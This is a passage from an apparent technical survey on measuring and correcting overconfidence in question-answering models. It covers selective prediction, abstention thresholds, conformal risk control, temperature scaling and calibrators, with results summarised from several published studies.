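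ECE is also biased upwards in small samples, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as error in either direction. If a perfectly calibrated model has an accuracy near 0.8 in each of ten equally full bins, its expected ECE is about 0.06 with 300 questions and 0.03 with 1,000. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between models mean little in tests of these sizes, and testers should compare ECE values only between sets of similar size.

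Bootstrap intervals show how much the results would vary with a different sample of questions. The tester randomly draws as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, and recalculates every measure. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of each measure's values form its interval. If resampling separates a question from any of its altered versions, the interval for a paired change will be wrong. For the smallest decision model, Delaunay's intervals for ECE were 0.03 to 0.08 on ordinary questions and 0.17 to 0.27 on HANS, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the 1,000-question example, the interval for the fall in accuracy of 0.6 would extend at most 0.05 either way.

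## Testing whether abstention removes the overconfident answers

Overconfidence on altered questions does less harm if the system declines to answer them. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. To test whether this removes the overconfident answers, a tester can mix original and altered questions, apply one threshold to all of them, and count the wrong answers the system still gives.

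### Coverage and selective risk

With a threshold γ, the system answers every question on which the model's confidence is at least γ. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage(γ) = (answers with confidence ≥ γ) / (all questions)

selective risk(γ) = (wrong answers with confidence ≥ γ) / (answers with confidence ≥ γ)

Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and usually risk too, because the extra answers have lower confidence. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. The area under it is the average risk over all levels, so a smaller area is better. Papers often abbreviate this area as AUC, but it is a different measure from AUROC. Someone who knows what error rate they can tolerate may prefer coverage at a fixed accuracy, which is the largest share of questions the system can answer while keeping,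 say, 80% of its answers right.

Like AUROC, these measures depend only on the order of the confidence scores, so a badly calibrated score can have an excellent curve. If every answer gets the same score, the curve is flat even when that score is perfectly calibrated.

Calibration matters again when someone derives the threshold from the cost of an error. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, give a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if

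p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right answer gains, the system should answer when the probability that its answer is correct is above 0.75. A system that applies this rule to an overconfident score will answer too often, even if the score ranks the answers well.

### One threshold for original and changed questions

The model that always picks the longest option gets 80% of the 1,000 original questions right and 20% of the 1,000 changed ones. The table combines the two sets and compares what happens if the model's confidence is 0.8 on every question with what happens if it falls to 0.4 on the changed ones. The last row is for a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

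| Confidence score | Coverage | Selective risk | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all questions, threshold 0.6 | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 on original, 0.4 on changed, threshold 0.6 | 50% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Perfect ranking, threshold just below the right answers | 50% | 0% | 0.15 |

In the first row, no threshold helps. At 0.8 or below, the system answers all 2,000 questions and gets 1,000 wrong, and above 0.8 it answers none. In the second row, any threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 removes all the changed questions, even though the model's confidence of 0.4 is still twice its accuracy on them. A threshold of 0.8 would also remove them if the model's confidence were 0.79, so successful abstention is not evidence of calibration. Abstaining also withholds the model's correct answers to 200 of the changed questions.

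The first row looks worse under the cost rule. With c = 3, the system answers every question and scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1 per question, while abstaining on all of them would score 0. When confidence falls to 0.4 on the changed questions, the score is 0.1.

A curve for the original questions alone can be misleading. The variant described earlier reports a confidence of 0.95 or 0.65, depending on how much longer the longest option is, and is calibrated on the original questions. A threshold of 0.9 gives 50% coverage at 5% risk on those questions. The changed questions have the same options, so the system answers half of those too. If the longest option is right on 20% of them regardless of how much longer it is, 80% of those answers are wrong, and the risk over an equal mixture of original and changed questions is 42.5%. The tester should therefore choose the threshold on original questions,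 keep it fixed, and add coverage and risk to the separate results for each type of alteration.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kamath and colleagues ran a test of this kind with real data. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD, then had it answer 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which included trivia and questions about news stories. It got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% of the questions in the other datasets. Nobody had altered the questions, so the test measures whether confidence falls far enough on unfamiliar material, not whether it depends on the question.

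As described earlier, accuracy at a MaxProb of 0.6 is about 80% on SQuAD and 45% elsewhere, but mixing the two sources can hide this difference. If equal numbers of answers from each source had that confidence, their combined accuracy would be 62.5%, and the gap measured by ECE would be only 0.025. A confidence threshold can't separate the two groups either, because their confidence is the same.

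The researchers compared MaxProb with a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first model's answer is correct. The calibrator used seven features, none of which describes the question directly: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest answer probabilities. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and one other dataset, then tested it on a mix of SQuAD and a third dataset. On average over 20 combinations of datasets, MaxProb could answer 48.2% of the questions at 80% accuracy, and the calibrator could answer 56.1%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have reached 74.9%.

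The calibrator answered more questions, but it removed few of the overconfident answers. The published averages give approximate counts for each group at 80% overall accuracy.

| | MaxProb | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions answered, of 4,000 | 2,380 | 3,030 |
| Accuracy on these | 92% | 89% |
| Unfamiliar questions answered, of 4,000 | 1,480 | 1,450 |
| Accuracy on these | 58% | 60% |

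All of the extra coverage came from SQuAD questions on which MaxProb had abstained. The number of wrong answers to unfamiliar questions fell only from about 620 to 590. If a user had asked only unfamiliar questions, about 40% of the system's answers would have been wrong, even though its advertised accuracy was 80%.

The test had to mix SQuAD questions with unfamiliar ones to reveal the problem. On either kind alone, the calibrator had almost no advantage over MaxProb. A model that is overconfident by a similar amount on all unfamiliar questions can still rank its answers to them well. The ranking goes wrong when those answers are mixed with better ones under the same threshold. Measuring selective prediction on altered questions alone may therefore miss the overconfidence that the test is meant to find.

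Abstaining on every unfamiliar question does not solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise questions from outside SQuAD and used its output as the confidence score. Coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 37.9%, because the detector rejected many unfamiliar questions that the model would have answered correctly and did not filter out the model's errors on SQuAD questions.

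Some of the correct answers that a system withholds are correct for a poor reason. The researchers examined 100 HotpotQA cases in which the system withheld a correct answer because the calibrator's confidence was low. In 65 of them, the passage contained only one phrase that could plausibly be the answer, so the model may have needed little of the question to find it. These abstentions count as mistakes in selective prediction, although caution was reasonable.

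Confidence thresholds detected unanswerable questions poorly. The researchers took 4,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0 and treated any answer with confidence below a threshold as "no answer". Even with the threshold that gave the highest score on this dataset, the calibrator scored 54.0 and MaxProb 53.1, while always abstaining scored 48.9. The unanswerable questions closely resemble the answerable ones, and a model without a "no answer" option gets all of them wrong. Altered questions with a missing or swapped detail resemble their originals in the same way, so thresholds will probably do poorly on them too, despite the more encouraging result on unfamiliar datasets.

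### Whether a better score than MaxProb exists

*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared MaxProb with several alternatives on 17 datasets. One alternative averages many runs of the model with random parts of the network switched off, another trains the model on softened answer labels, and three use calibrators. None was consistently and considerably better than MaxProb. Most of them slightly reduced the area under the curve on familiar data, but these gains almost disappeared on unfamiliar data.

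This result conflicts less with that of Kamath and colleagues than it seems. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on familiar data and tested each dataset separately. Kamath and colleagues also found little benefit on unmixed data, and their calibrator's coverage was 53.7% rather than 56.1% when they trained it on SQuAD alone.

On adversarial datasets, designed to mislead models, all the alternatives did worse than MaxProb on average in natural language inference and duplicate-sentence detection, though there were exceptions in individual results. The inference datasets included HANS, where word overlap is misleading. For question answering, an appendix lists an adversarial average without naming the datasets, and most of the alternatives did slightly better than MaxProb on it (areas of 33.1 to 33.3, against 33.7).

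MaxProb did very badly on some of these sets. For a model that had learned to recognise duplicate questions, the area was 2.0 on familiar pairs and 60.9 on pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The second figure means an average error rate of 61% on a yes-or-no task, so reversing every answer would have improved the results. When a shortcut fails this thoroughly, the model's most confident answers can be no more likely to be right than the rest, so raising the threshold doesn't help.

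### Image and video questions

The most accurate model tested by Whitehead and colleagues answered 70% of ordinary questions about photographs correctly. To keep errors to 1% of the answers it gave, it could answer only 6.8% of the questions with MaxProb, or about 15.7% with a selector, a calibrator that also receives the model's internal representations of the image and the question. Ranking its answers perfectly by correctness would have allowed 65.7%. Higher accuracy did not guarantee that a model could answer more questions under this limit, since another model with 67.5% accuracy could answer slightly more with MaxProb.

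They also trained selectors that saw only part of the input. Each figure is the percentage of questions the system could answer at the given risk.

| What the selector sees | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Question | 0.02 | 10.8 | 34.0 | 76.3 |
| Answer probabilities | 5.1 | 34.6 | 54.3 | 82.0 |
| All inputs | 12.9 | 36.3 | 55.6 | 82.3 |

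At 20% risk, a selector that received neither the image nor the answer did nearly as well as one that received everything, presumably because it had learned which kinds of question the model usually gets right. At 1% risk, the restricted selector was useless. A confidence score that ignores part of the input can therefore do well at a lenient risk level, so testers should include a strict one.

Testing a strict risk limit such as 1% requires many questions. Whitehead and colleagues used 106,000. With 1,000 questions, coverage of 6.8% would leave 68 answers, and a single error would put the risk above 1%. They also left the questions unaltered, so their results show how well the scores rank ordinary answers but not how the scores respond when the question changes.

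In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave a model less evidence for the same questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first from up to 18 frames per video and then from 6. The threshold on its stated confidence was 0.71 both times.

| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
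| Error rate without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Coverage at threshold 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at threshold 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

The model's confidence fell by about 3% when the number of frames fell by 67%, and Ortiz concludes from this that the model doesn't recognise when it lacks information. But confidence should follow accuracy, which fell by only 4 percentage points, so a drop of 3 points in mean confidence is about right. The fixed threshold also worked, since the system answered fewer questions at the same risk.

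The evidence of overconfidence is stronger when Ortiz's token probabilities serve as the confidence score and the model sees only half of each video. With frames from the first half, accuracy was 5 points lower than with the full set, but the average probability of the top option was only 1 point lower. So even for a single model, whether abstention works can depend on the score and on the type of missing evidence.

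### When the model decides whether to answer

Current language models can abstain in words, by saying that they don't know or by asking for the missing detail. The tester then has no threshold to vary, so the result is a single pair of coverage and risk values instead of a curve.

*AbstentionBench*, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer directly. They include SQuAD 2.0, questions with false premises, and medical questions without the patient's details. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. A model that refused everything would have perfect recall, so the researchers also checked for abstention on answerable questions and found it was generally rare.

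Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on the medical ones. Among Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the larger ones were hardly better than the smaller ones. Two models with additional training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, and often invented the missing details. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt that their final answers left out. Letting one of them reason at greater length made it more accurate on answerable questions but didn't improve its abstention, which got worse on one set of mathematics problems.

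These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. A small language model classified which replies were abstentions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable. A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall considerably, so part of the failure came from how the models interpreted their task.

A more recent study, *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), measured both coverage and risk on altered questions. The researchers gave 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They then removed the person or thing each question was about and scored the responses against the original answer. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

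| | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| No answer, or a request for the missing detail | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Coverage | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Selective risk | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The models abstained on a third of the incomplete questions, but users would have received almost as many wrong answers as before. Selective risk rose because the number of right answers fell much more than the number of wrong ones. Fourteen questions were faulty even in full, because they referred to answer options missing from the prompt. Without them, selective risk still rose from 34.1% to 48.8%.

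Risk rose from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super, although both abstained about equally often. The averages combine questions that were still easy to guess with others that had become hopeless. Some "wrong" answers may have been true of a different chief, but a user who had Geronimo in mind would still have been misled.

The wording of the answers was a poor guide to whether they were correct. Only 27% of wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might", compared with 22% of wrong answers to full questions. Across both versions, hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56. The model named the subject it had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 6% of its answers to incomplete questions. Sadi and colleagues could not get token probabilities, so they could not test whether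 a threshold on those would have caught more errors.

The scoring rule had a large effect. Both human raters at first marked most requests for the missing detail as wrong answers, and they agreed closely with each other. The researchers later relabelled 238 such replies to incomplete questions as abstentions, and these make up almost all the abstentions in the right-hand column. Under the original labels, the models would have appeared to answer everything and to be far less accurate.

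### Checking which answers the model withholds

A model can lower its selective risk simply by answering only easy questions, and the removed-subject study can't show whether the withheld answers would have been wrong. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use a second step to find out. Whenever a model abstains, they ask it for its best guess anyway and score the guess. They then calculate

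J = P(abstained | best answer wrong) − P(abstained | best answer right)

J is 1 if the model withholds exactly its wrong answers and 0 if it withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate. In the 2,000-question example, a system that abstains on all the changed questions withholds 800 of 1,000 wrong answers and 200 of 1,000 right ones, so J is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Zong and colleagues tested abstention on PopQA, whose factual questions all have answers. When they told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions. It withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones, a difference (J) of 0.35. A threshold on its stated confidence, set so that it answered 56% of the questions, withheld 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones, for a J of 0.48. With the same "I don't know" instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the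 questions and Llama 3 8B almost none. An instruction to abstain is therefore a poor substitute for a threshold, because it is hard to predict how cautious the instruction will make a particular model.

The second step needs care with altered questions. If the missing detail leaves two equally likely answers, half of the forced guesses will be right by luck, and abstaining on those is not a mistake. The tester can allow for this by comparing J with its value for a model that abstains on exactly the questions without a determinable answer.

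### What a risk guarantee assumes

Some applications need a limit on the error rate rather than an estimate of it. Conformal risk control sets the threshold with such a limit in mind. The tester applies a candidate threshold to a set of calibration questions with known answers, and counts n answers and k errors. An upper confidence limit on the true error rate is then

U(k, n) = the 1 − δ quantile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution

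The tester sets α, the largest error rate they will accept, and picks the threshold with the highest coverage among those where U is at most α. With δ = 0.05, the true error rate should exceed α in no more than about 5% of cases. For α = 0.10, a threshold can meet this limit only if the model answered at least 29 calibration questions, even if it made no errors, because a model with a true error rate of 10% would get 28 in a row right slightly more than 5% of the time.

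The guarantee holds for any model and any confidence score, provided that the calibration questions and the later ones are exchangeable. In practice, they must come from the same source in the same proportions, so that any question could equally well have been in either set. Altered questions break this assumption if the calibration set lacks them. In the example, 200 errors on 1,000 original questions give an upper limit of about 22% on the error rate, so a tester who accepts 25% errors would approve a threshold of 0.8. But if half of the later questions are altered, the error rate is 50%.

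Adding changed questions to the calibration set restores the guarantee, but the system can still answer the original questions only if its confidence is lower on the changed ones. If confidence is 0.8 on every calibration question and half of the answers are wrong, no threshold meets the error limit, so the system abstains on every question. If confidence falls to 0.4 on the changed half, a threshold of 0.6 meets the limit and the system answers the original half.

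Even a change in the proportions of easy and hard questions can make an abstention threshold miss its target error rate. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) sorted grade-school science questions into easy, medium and hard. They calibrated a threshold on equal numbers of each to keep the error rate within 10%, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of 500 trials, compared with 11% of trials when the proportions stayed the same. The error rate never exceeded 10% when each level of difficulty had its own threshold.

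The three levels were based on the model's own confidence, and this choice may exaggerate the effect. When they were based on another model's confidence instead, a single threshold failed in 31% of trials and separate thresholds failed in 2%. With a threshold calibrated on the standard prompt, asking Qwen to reason step by step raised its risk from 7% to 20%. Recalibrating on the new prompt brought the risk back to 7%, but coverage dropped from 67% to 36%.

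A guarantee for each group prevents good results on one from hiding bad results on another. Calibrating each group separately at δ = 0.05 is not enough, because with five groups the chance that at least one exceeds its limit could be as high as 25%. Salem and colleagues therefore divide δ by the number of groups. They also arrange the groups in a hierarchy so that a question that fails its own group's threshold can still pass a broader one. On the science questions, their full method had no violations for two of the three models, but coverage was 22 and 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold.

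A tester knows which questions they altered, but a system in use receives only the question and has difficulty telling which group it belongs to. The system can easily group questions by subject, length or the presence of a passage, because these are visible. It still has to find out whether a detail is missing, and checking whether a shortcut gives the right answer requires the answer key.

A separate check for missing or changed details could assign the groups, but its errors would add to the risk. Suppose the check sorts 90% of the original and 90% of the changed questions correctly, and the system answers only those classed as original. The system then answers 900 original questions, with 180 errors, and 100 changed ones, with 80 errors. Coverage is still 50%, but the risk is 26% instead of 20%, so a tester who accepts at most 25% errors would have to reject the system.

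## Correcting confidence that does not depend on the question

A threshold can remove overconfident answers only if the model's confidence is lower on them than on its other answers. If it isn't, the tester can try to correct the confidence. Some corrections use only answers the model has already given, others run the model again with part of the input changed, and the most demanding retrain the model. To separate an original question from an altered one, a correction has to use information that differs between them.

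### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's confidence scores with a single number. It requires the probabilities of the possible answers and a set of questions with known answers. A network computes a raw score z_k for each answer k and converts these scores to probabilities. Guo and colleagues first divide them by a temperature T:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

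A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The tester chooses the temperature T that makes the known right answers most probable overall. A tester without the raw scores can get the same result by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. The top answer never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

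This works well when a model is overconfident by a similar amount on all inputs. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, it reduced the ECE of an image classifier from 0.165 to 0.013. But suppose a model is given the passage about Ada and Ben and ignores the verb in the question. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to Friday and 0.1 to Monday in both cases below.

| Question | Right answer | Confidence in Friday | The same with T = 2 |
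|---|---|---|---|
| "When was the report reviewed?" (original) | Friday | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| "When was it drafted?" (altered) | Monday | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The two questions get the same confidence at every temperature, because the formula uses only the scores, which are identical. If the tester fits T on equal numbers of both questions, the best temperature is infinite and each day gets 0.5, which is too low for the first question and too high for the second. If the tester fits T only on original questions and the model answers them all correctly, the best temperature is 0, and confidence in Friday rises to 1 for both questions. Mattei and Loureiro warn that a small set without errors can have this effect, and mention keeping T at 1 or above as a simple precaution.

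Even when questions are unaltered, a temperature fitted on one dataset may not suit another. Jiang and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.35 on one group of multiple-choice datasets, but the best value for another group was 1.13. When Si and colleagues fitted a temperature on Natural Questions, ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.04 on that dataset but only from 0.42 to 0.12 on SQuAD.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's. This requires no probabilities, but it may also lower confidence on every question alike. Mattei and Loureiro also describe extensions in which a second network chooses a temperature for each input. Such a network could tell the two questions about the report apart if it used the verb that the first model ignored.

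### Calibrators that see the question and the passage

The calibrator that Kamath and colleagues trained received no description of the question. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, gave a calibrator a description of both the question and the passage. The question-answering model reads the two together and computes 768 numbers for each token in its final layer. The researchers averaged these over all n tokens:

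φ(q, c) = (1/n) Σ h_i

Here q is the question, c is the passage, and h_i is the list of numbers for token i. The calibrator, a set of decision trees, received these averages and 17 features like those Kamath and colleagues used. It learned to predict whether the model's answer exactly matched the right one.

They also paraphrased each question or passage by machine-translating it into French or German and back, so "When did Edward return?" became "When did Edward come back?" The model read the new version, and the calibrator received a second set of averages. Of 100 paraphrased questions the researchers checked, 71 kept their meaning, 12 changed it, and 17 were unclear.

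On a mixture of SQuAD and Natural Questions, the system could answer 49.2% of the questions at 80% accuracy with MaxProb, 53.4% with the earlier features, and 60.7% when those features were combined with averages from the original and paraphrased passages. The next table covers two harder sets, Jia and Liang's distractor sentences and SQuAD 2.0. In the table, "accuracy" is the percentage of answers the calibrator correctly classified as right or wrong, and "coverage" is the percentage of questions the system could answer with 80% of those answers correct. The new features use paraphrased passages for the distractor set and paraphrased questions for SQuAD 2.0.

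| Test set | Calibrator's training data | Accuracy, earlier features | Accuracy, new features | Coverage, earlier features | Coverage, new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | Distractors | 52.4 | 62.8 | 25.4 | 37.3 |
| Distractors | Ordinary questions | 52.4 | 54.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0 | 57.6 | 62.6 | 31.7 | 35.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Ordinary questions | 54.8 | 58.1 | 29.6 | 32.9 |

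On the distractors, the new features improved accuracy by 10.4 points when the calibrator had trained on about 800 other distractors, but by only 2.5 points when it had trained on 6,000 ordinary questions. The first calibrator therefore seems to have learned to recognise failures on this type of alteration, rather than answers that don't fit their questions in general.

Part of the improvement on ordinary questions probably came from recognising which kinds of items are hard. One version of the calibrator used only a general-purpose BERT model's representation of the question and passage. On a mixture of SQuAD and HotpotQA, it correctly predicted whether an answer was right 63.5% of the time, compared with 58.2% for MaxProb. This version is useful because it needs no access to the question-answering model beyond a few thousand answers marked right or wrong. But because it doesn't use the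 model's answer or its probability, it would give "Friday" and "Monday" the same score as answers to the same question.

A calibrator that receives the question may also make little use of it, because an 11-word question is a small part of an average over a whole passage. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the averages, items from different datasets were almost completely separate, but right and wrong answers overlapped much more. A tester can check whether a calibrator uses the question by recomputing the averages with each question swapped for one from another item. If the predictions remain as accurate, the calibrator was relying on the passage and the scores.

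### Training a calibrator on altered evidence

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) tested whether confidence falls when the evidence changes. Their main model reads 100 Wikipedia passages for each question and writes an answer. They selected questions it answered correctly and altered the passages in two ways.

The first was to replace the right answer with a random one of the same type in some passages, so that "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" became "the 1936 Bills won the AFC East". With half the relevant passages altered, the evidence conflicts and confidence should fall. On Natural Questions, the model's probability fell in 50% of cases, as expected if it had moved up or down at random. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it fell in 70%. A separate calibrator did somewhat better, lowering its confidence in 56% of cases on Natural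 Questions and 80% on TriviaQA. These figures count any drop in confidence, however small.

The second alteration changed the verb in the sentence about the Bills to "did not win", "might win", "will win" or "lost", so that the sentence no longer supported the answer. When the researchers changed every sentence that contained the answer, the model still gave that answer 71% to 87% of the time, depending on the type of change. The calibrator's score fell in only 30% to 40% of examples.

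Chen and colleagues then trained new calibrators on pairs of examples that shared a question, one with its usual passages and one with conflicting passages. The calibrator had to accept the answer in the first example and reject the answer in the second. The conflicts came from random substitutions, from passages that answered two readings of an ambiguous question, or from differences between the 2018 and 2021 editions of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

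| Calibrator's training data | Ordinary questions | Random substitutions | Ambiguous questions | Two editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model's probability) | 66.3 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 62.9 | 12.6 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Random substitutions | 63.6 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 28.6 |
| Ambiguous questions | 59.8 | 42.2 | 87.9 | 79.8 |
| Two editions | 59.1 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 92.9 |
| All three conflicts | 64.6 | 98.2 | 54.5 | 72.6 |

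A calibrator that accepted every answer would be right on half of each conflict set, so the very low figures probably count only the conflicting versions, or only pairs with both decisions right. Either way, training on random substitutions almost solved that type of conflict but hardly helped with ambiguous questions. Random substitutions may have been easy to detect because they produce absurd statements, such as a team winning a division title decades before it existed. Training on the realistic conflicts transferred better, although there were far fewer of them. All the calibrators were a little worse than the model's own probability on ordinary questions.

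### Subtracting the score without the question

A tester who can run the model again and read its probabilities can measure how much the question raised the probability of each option. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, score an option a by

score(a) = log P(a | question) − log P(a | no question)

A short neutral text, such as "? the answer is:", replaces the missing question. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities. For example, a model that favors Friday whatever the question is may give Friday too much probability when asked when the report was drafted.

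| | Friday | Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the question | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability without it | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Ratio, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The question doubled Monday's probability, but Friday still ranked first because it started with a much higher probability. Dividing by the starting probabilities removes that advantage, so the model now gives the right answer. If the model had ignored the question completely, both ratios would be 1 and each day would get 0.5. The correction can therefore amplify a weak response to the question and show when there was none, but it can't supply the right answer if the model ignored the question.

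Holtzman and colleagues designed the score for cases where a correct answer gets a low probability because its wording is unusual, which is a different problem. "Whirlpool bath" loses to "puddle" partly because the model gives some of the probability to "bathtub". With the largest GPT-3 model, division raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC. The study did not measure calibration.

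The main objection to subtraction is that it also discards legitimate prior knowledge. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | question) ∝ P(a | no question) × P(question | a)

and dividing by the first factor leaves only the second. Suppose 80% of questions about the report concern the review, and someone asks only "When was the report?" Friday is right 80% of the time, and a calibrated model gives it 0.8 both with this question and without any. Division lowers that to 0.5, so it makes a calibrated model underconfident. Similarly, a model that rules out "David" as the name of a sister is using knowledge, even though it doesn't need the passage to do so. Balepur and colleagues found that models often use the same strategies with the full question as with the options alone, so a score from the options is not all shortcut.

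One approach is to remove only the influences on confidence that can't be evidence for an answer. For example, models often prefer certain option letters, though the letter has nothing to do with whether an option is right. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tests a correction for this preference on 41 open models. It estimates each model's letter preferences from 5% of the items and divides them out of the rest, without correcting for the content of the options.

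Another approach is to vary how much is subtracted. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) reviews methods that compare a model's probabilities with and without a passage while it writes. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found that a fixed correction hurts when the passage agrees with what the model already knows, so they correct more when the two sets of probabilities differ more. This protects prior knowledge, but the same rule applied to questions would miss cases where the model ignores the question completely. The probabilities with and without the question would be identical, so the method would change nothing and the confidence would stay high.

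*Counterfactual VQA* (2020) also uses subtraction, but for questions about images. It subtracts the effect of the question alone from the combined effect of the question and the image. The same objection applies, because the question alone can be useful evidence. For example, most bananas are yellow, so a question about a banana's color already suggests the likely answer.

### Comparing answers with and without the question

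If the tester can see only the model's text replies, they can run the model twice, with and without the question, and distrust any answer that stays the same. This would flag every answer from a model that always picks the longest option. It would also flag some good answers, because when a passage contains only one date, the model gives the same answer with or without the question "When did it happen?"

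Memorized facts cause many more false alarms when the check removes the passage instead. A model that knows the capital of France will say "Paris" whether or not it has a passage about France. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) removed the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly without a passage from its test sets. This reduced HotpotQA from 7,405 questions to 2,291 and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset, from 12,576 to 5,672. If GPT-4o gave the same right answers with the passages, the check would wrongly flag 69% of all its answers on HotpotQA and 55% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

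The check also misses models that ignore only part of the question. If a model ignores only the verb, its wrong answer about the drafting will probably pass. Replacing the question with a similar one that has a different answer is a stricter test, but someone has to write the second question.

It is therefore better to treat an unchanged answer as evidence about accuracy than to reject it. On questions with known answers, the tester can measure accuracy separately for answers that changed and answers that didn't, and use those two figures as confidence scores. If 70% of unchanged answers are right, each unchanged answer gets a score of 0.7. That score will hold for later questions only if they contain a similar mix of memorized facts and altered questions.

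### Identifying what is missing, then checking for it

Jain and Garimella use text replies in a different way, by asking a model what information it would need to answer the question. Their method has three steps:

1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the question and passage and states what information is missing. It does this five times, because a single reply is unreliable.
2. A program compares the five statements and selects the one most similar to the others. If the statements have too little in common, the method can default to calling the passage insufficient.
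3. A stronger model, GPT-4o, searches the passage for the supposedly missing information. If it finds the information, the passage is sufficient. Otherwise, it is insufficient.

The third step is necessary because a model that is asked what is missing may report a gap that does not exist. The table gives the percentage of passages that each method classified correctly. In the direct method, GPT-4o judges whether the passage is sufficient.

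| Dataset | Direct judgement | Identify, then verify |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| MuSiQue-Full (several reasoning steps) | 59.5 | 72.1 |
| Questions about BBC news | 63.9 | 78.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9 | 69.5 |
| FaithEval | 78.1 | 57.6 |

The method helped most on questions that require inference and did badly on the last two datasets, where only explicit statements count. One FaithEval question asks who owns the rail lines in Victoria, but the passage names only the companies that operate trains there. The method classified the passage as sufficient on the assumption that the operators own the lines. In effect, it treated "owns" as "operates", which is the kind of neglect it should detect.

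When Jain and Garimella told the verifier to reject inferences, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90.2% on FaithEval. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they made the change after analysing errors on these datasets, and they used the part of FaithEval in which the passages lack the answer, where a stricter verifier can hardly do worse. They give no results for the strict version on the datasets that need inference, where it would probably reject more good passages.

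The method evaluates the question and the passage, but not the model's answer. It can flag "When was it printed?" as unanswerable because the passage doesn't mention printing. It can't detect when a model wrongly answers "Friday" to a question about the drafting, because the passage does contain the information needed to answer that question.

### Training a model to decline

A developer who can change the model's weights can train it on altered inputs. Feng and colleagues trained models on shortened questions, using an entropy term that rewarded uncertainty. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* applies the idea to questions with missing or wrong images.

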